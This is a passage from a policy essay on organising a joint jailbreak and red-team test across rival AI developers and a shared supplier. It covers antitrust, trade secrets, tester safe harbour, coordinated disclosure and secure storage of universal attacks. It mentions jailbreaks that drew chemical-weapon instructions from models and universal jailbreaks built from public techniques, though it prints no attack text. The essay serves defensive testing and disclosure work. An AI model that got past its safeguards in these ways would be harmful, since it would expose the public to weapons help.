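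Officials reply that antitrust law already leaves room for safety work. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI also said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These assurances are useful but don't bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, who can bring their own cases.

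The legal risk depends on what the developers exchange. Mondaq considers technical details, such as model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques, much safer to discuss than release dates, investment or the pace of development. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether rivals who agree to slow or coordinate new releases need special protection. Such an agreement is a harder case than a joint test, in which developers can share attack records and still decide separately when to release their models.

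Two parts of the proposed test would still need care. First, measuring failover requires knowing each developer's spare capacity and roughly how many customers might move, which rivals shouldn't learn about each other. The developers could give these figures only to the organiser, which would publish a combined result. Second, an agreement to release no new models until everyone has repaired a shared flaw could look like a restriction on output, so each developer should set its own repair and release dates.

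The Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration, but according to Just Security this often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency. A joint test takes months to prepare anyway, so the organiser could ask for a review while building the replicas.

A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, with two members of the House, would give more certainty. It would protect information-sharing and assistance aimed at six kinds of serious AI security risk, including some weaknesses that let outsiders gain unauthorised access. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. A test of whether customers can switch chatbots during an ordinary outage might not qualify. The Just Security article is not neutral on the bill, since its authors' institute advised the sponsors. By September lawmakers had added the bill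 to an annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Antitrust law is thus a good reason to keep a joint test narrow, but a poor reason to refuse one.

### Trade secrets and legal protection

Developers may worry that a joint test would reveal how their safeguards work. The organiser can reduce this risk by keeping the full records and giving each developer only the results for its own models. X, for example, would receive the results that concern its filter. Developers could also run their own replicas and let the testers attack from outside, so no developer would have to hand over a model or its settings.

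In a small group, even summary figures reveal something about the other developers. If the organiser tells C that 12 of its 24 failures were triple failures and identifies them, C learns 12 attacks that work on both rivals. The organiser could delay these details until all three have made repairs. It could also recruit more developers, so that a statement such as "four of seven failed" wouldn't reveal which ones failed.

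Testers need protection too, because attacking a model often breaks the developer's terms of use. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no public channel for reporting flaws. Where policies dealt with specific weaknesses, they accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time but reports of jailbreaks only 27%. A safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules, appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

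Official advice is becoming more favourable to testers. In July 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance for companies on running disclosure programmes, including safe-harbour language, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

The participants in a joint test could write testers' legal protection into a contract instead of relying on public policies. But permission from A, B, C and X doesn't cover systems that belong to anyone else, so a tester who strays outside the agreed scope could still face legal action. A contract also can't authorise a crime. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing sexual abuse images of children, real or AI-generated, can be a crime even for someone who wants to report the flaw that produced them. The organiser should therefore exclude attacks that could produce such material.

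### Telling every affected developer

In software security, people who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and give them time to fix it before publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version of this practice for AI that would also cover harms other than security breaches. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) added proposals for how outside testers should report flaws and how the reports should reach everyone affected.

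Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might well have the same flaw. Someone who finds a shared flaw usually has to report it to each company separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological or chemical weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer about an attack that also works on its model. Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows participants to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for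 a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

The contract for a joint test should state that the organiser may notify every affected developer and supplier. It should also require each participant to name someone who will answer these notices.

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to send one report to all the organisations a flaw affects. At its release in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few of them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). According to Carnegie Mellon University, one route sends reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through shared training data, APIs or models built on other models.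 A shared-component test would look for these flaws, so its organiser couldn't yet rely on the tool alone.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies of a flaw at the same time. It would give developers limited time to fix it, then publish how long each one took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so his organisation might gain work from such a system. The proposal is still sound, because a developer that hears about a flaw weeks after its rivals has less time to fix it before the details leak.

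The repair period is hard to set when developers work at different speeds. If A needs two weeks and C needs three months, publishing after two weeks exposes C's customers, but waiting for C leaves everyone else uninformed. The organiser could announce the type of attack and the number of developers affected on a fixed date, and withhold the attack's wording until the last repair is finished.

Developers and the organiser would also need to agree on which flaws are urgent. Anthropic has published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks and invited criticism. CNAS, an American think tank, suggests four measures: how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single replies, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it. CNAS calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works for many different requests, even if it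 works on only one developer's models. An attack that does moderate harm on every model could score low on the CNAS scale even though it defeats every backup. A joint test should therefore also record how many developers are affected.

### One list of attacks that work everywhere

The 12 attacks that beat all three developers would be the most useful and most dangerous result of the test. Someone who stole the list could attack every participant before any of them had fixed the flaws. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their tool doesn't store reports centrally, and the person who files a report decides who receives it.

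A joint test needs some central records, because someone has to compare the results. But the organiser could store the attacks separately from the results and identify them in the results only by number. A thief would then need both files to know which attacks worked everywhere. The organiser could also report the 12 attacks as soon as it had confirmed them, and delete their wording after the retest.

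The attacks would still exist if the test were cancelled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Capable attackers may already have similar jailbreaks. This argument is weaker for a flaw in X's filter or servers, which might take months of privileged access to find. The organiser should report such a flaw to X at once and tell the developers only what they need to protect themselves until X has fixed it.

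### Who should organise the test

CNAS recommends that the US government, through CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry and coordinate disclosure. A government can contribute intelligence about real attackers and may find it easier than a company to bring rival developers together.

Developers might hesitate to show a government their worst results, however. In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak in Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so before joining a CAISI test, a developer would reasonably want a written promise about how the department could use the results. Foreign developers would have even more reason to refuse.

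The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement, which would give it a head start in organizing a joint test. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any start-ups. If the Forum ran the test, its members would be supervising a test of their own systems, and antitrust officials might ask whether it had shut out smaller rivals.

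An independent evaluator would have more technical skill than most public bodies and less reason than an industry group to want a flattering result. But it can't make anyone act on its findings. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious the flaws are and decide for themselves when to fix them. Many evaluators also earn money from the developers they test. An evaluator that ran every joint test would itself become a shared component, with the same risks as Irregular, so the organisers should change evaluators between tests.

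It would probably be best for an independent evaluator to run the attacks, and for a public body without the power to ban models to approve the stop rules and check that the evaluator reported every result. The Forum could recruit its members, and the public body could invite everyone else. CERT/CC could handle disclosure, because it has coordinated repairs between rival software companies since 1988. Humane Intelligence's exercises with NIST and Singapore, and Gray Swan's competition with the UK AI Security Institute, also divided the work between an outside organisation and a public body, though neither had to deal with a supplier that the developers shared.
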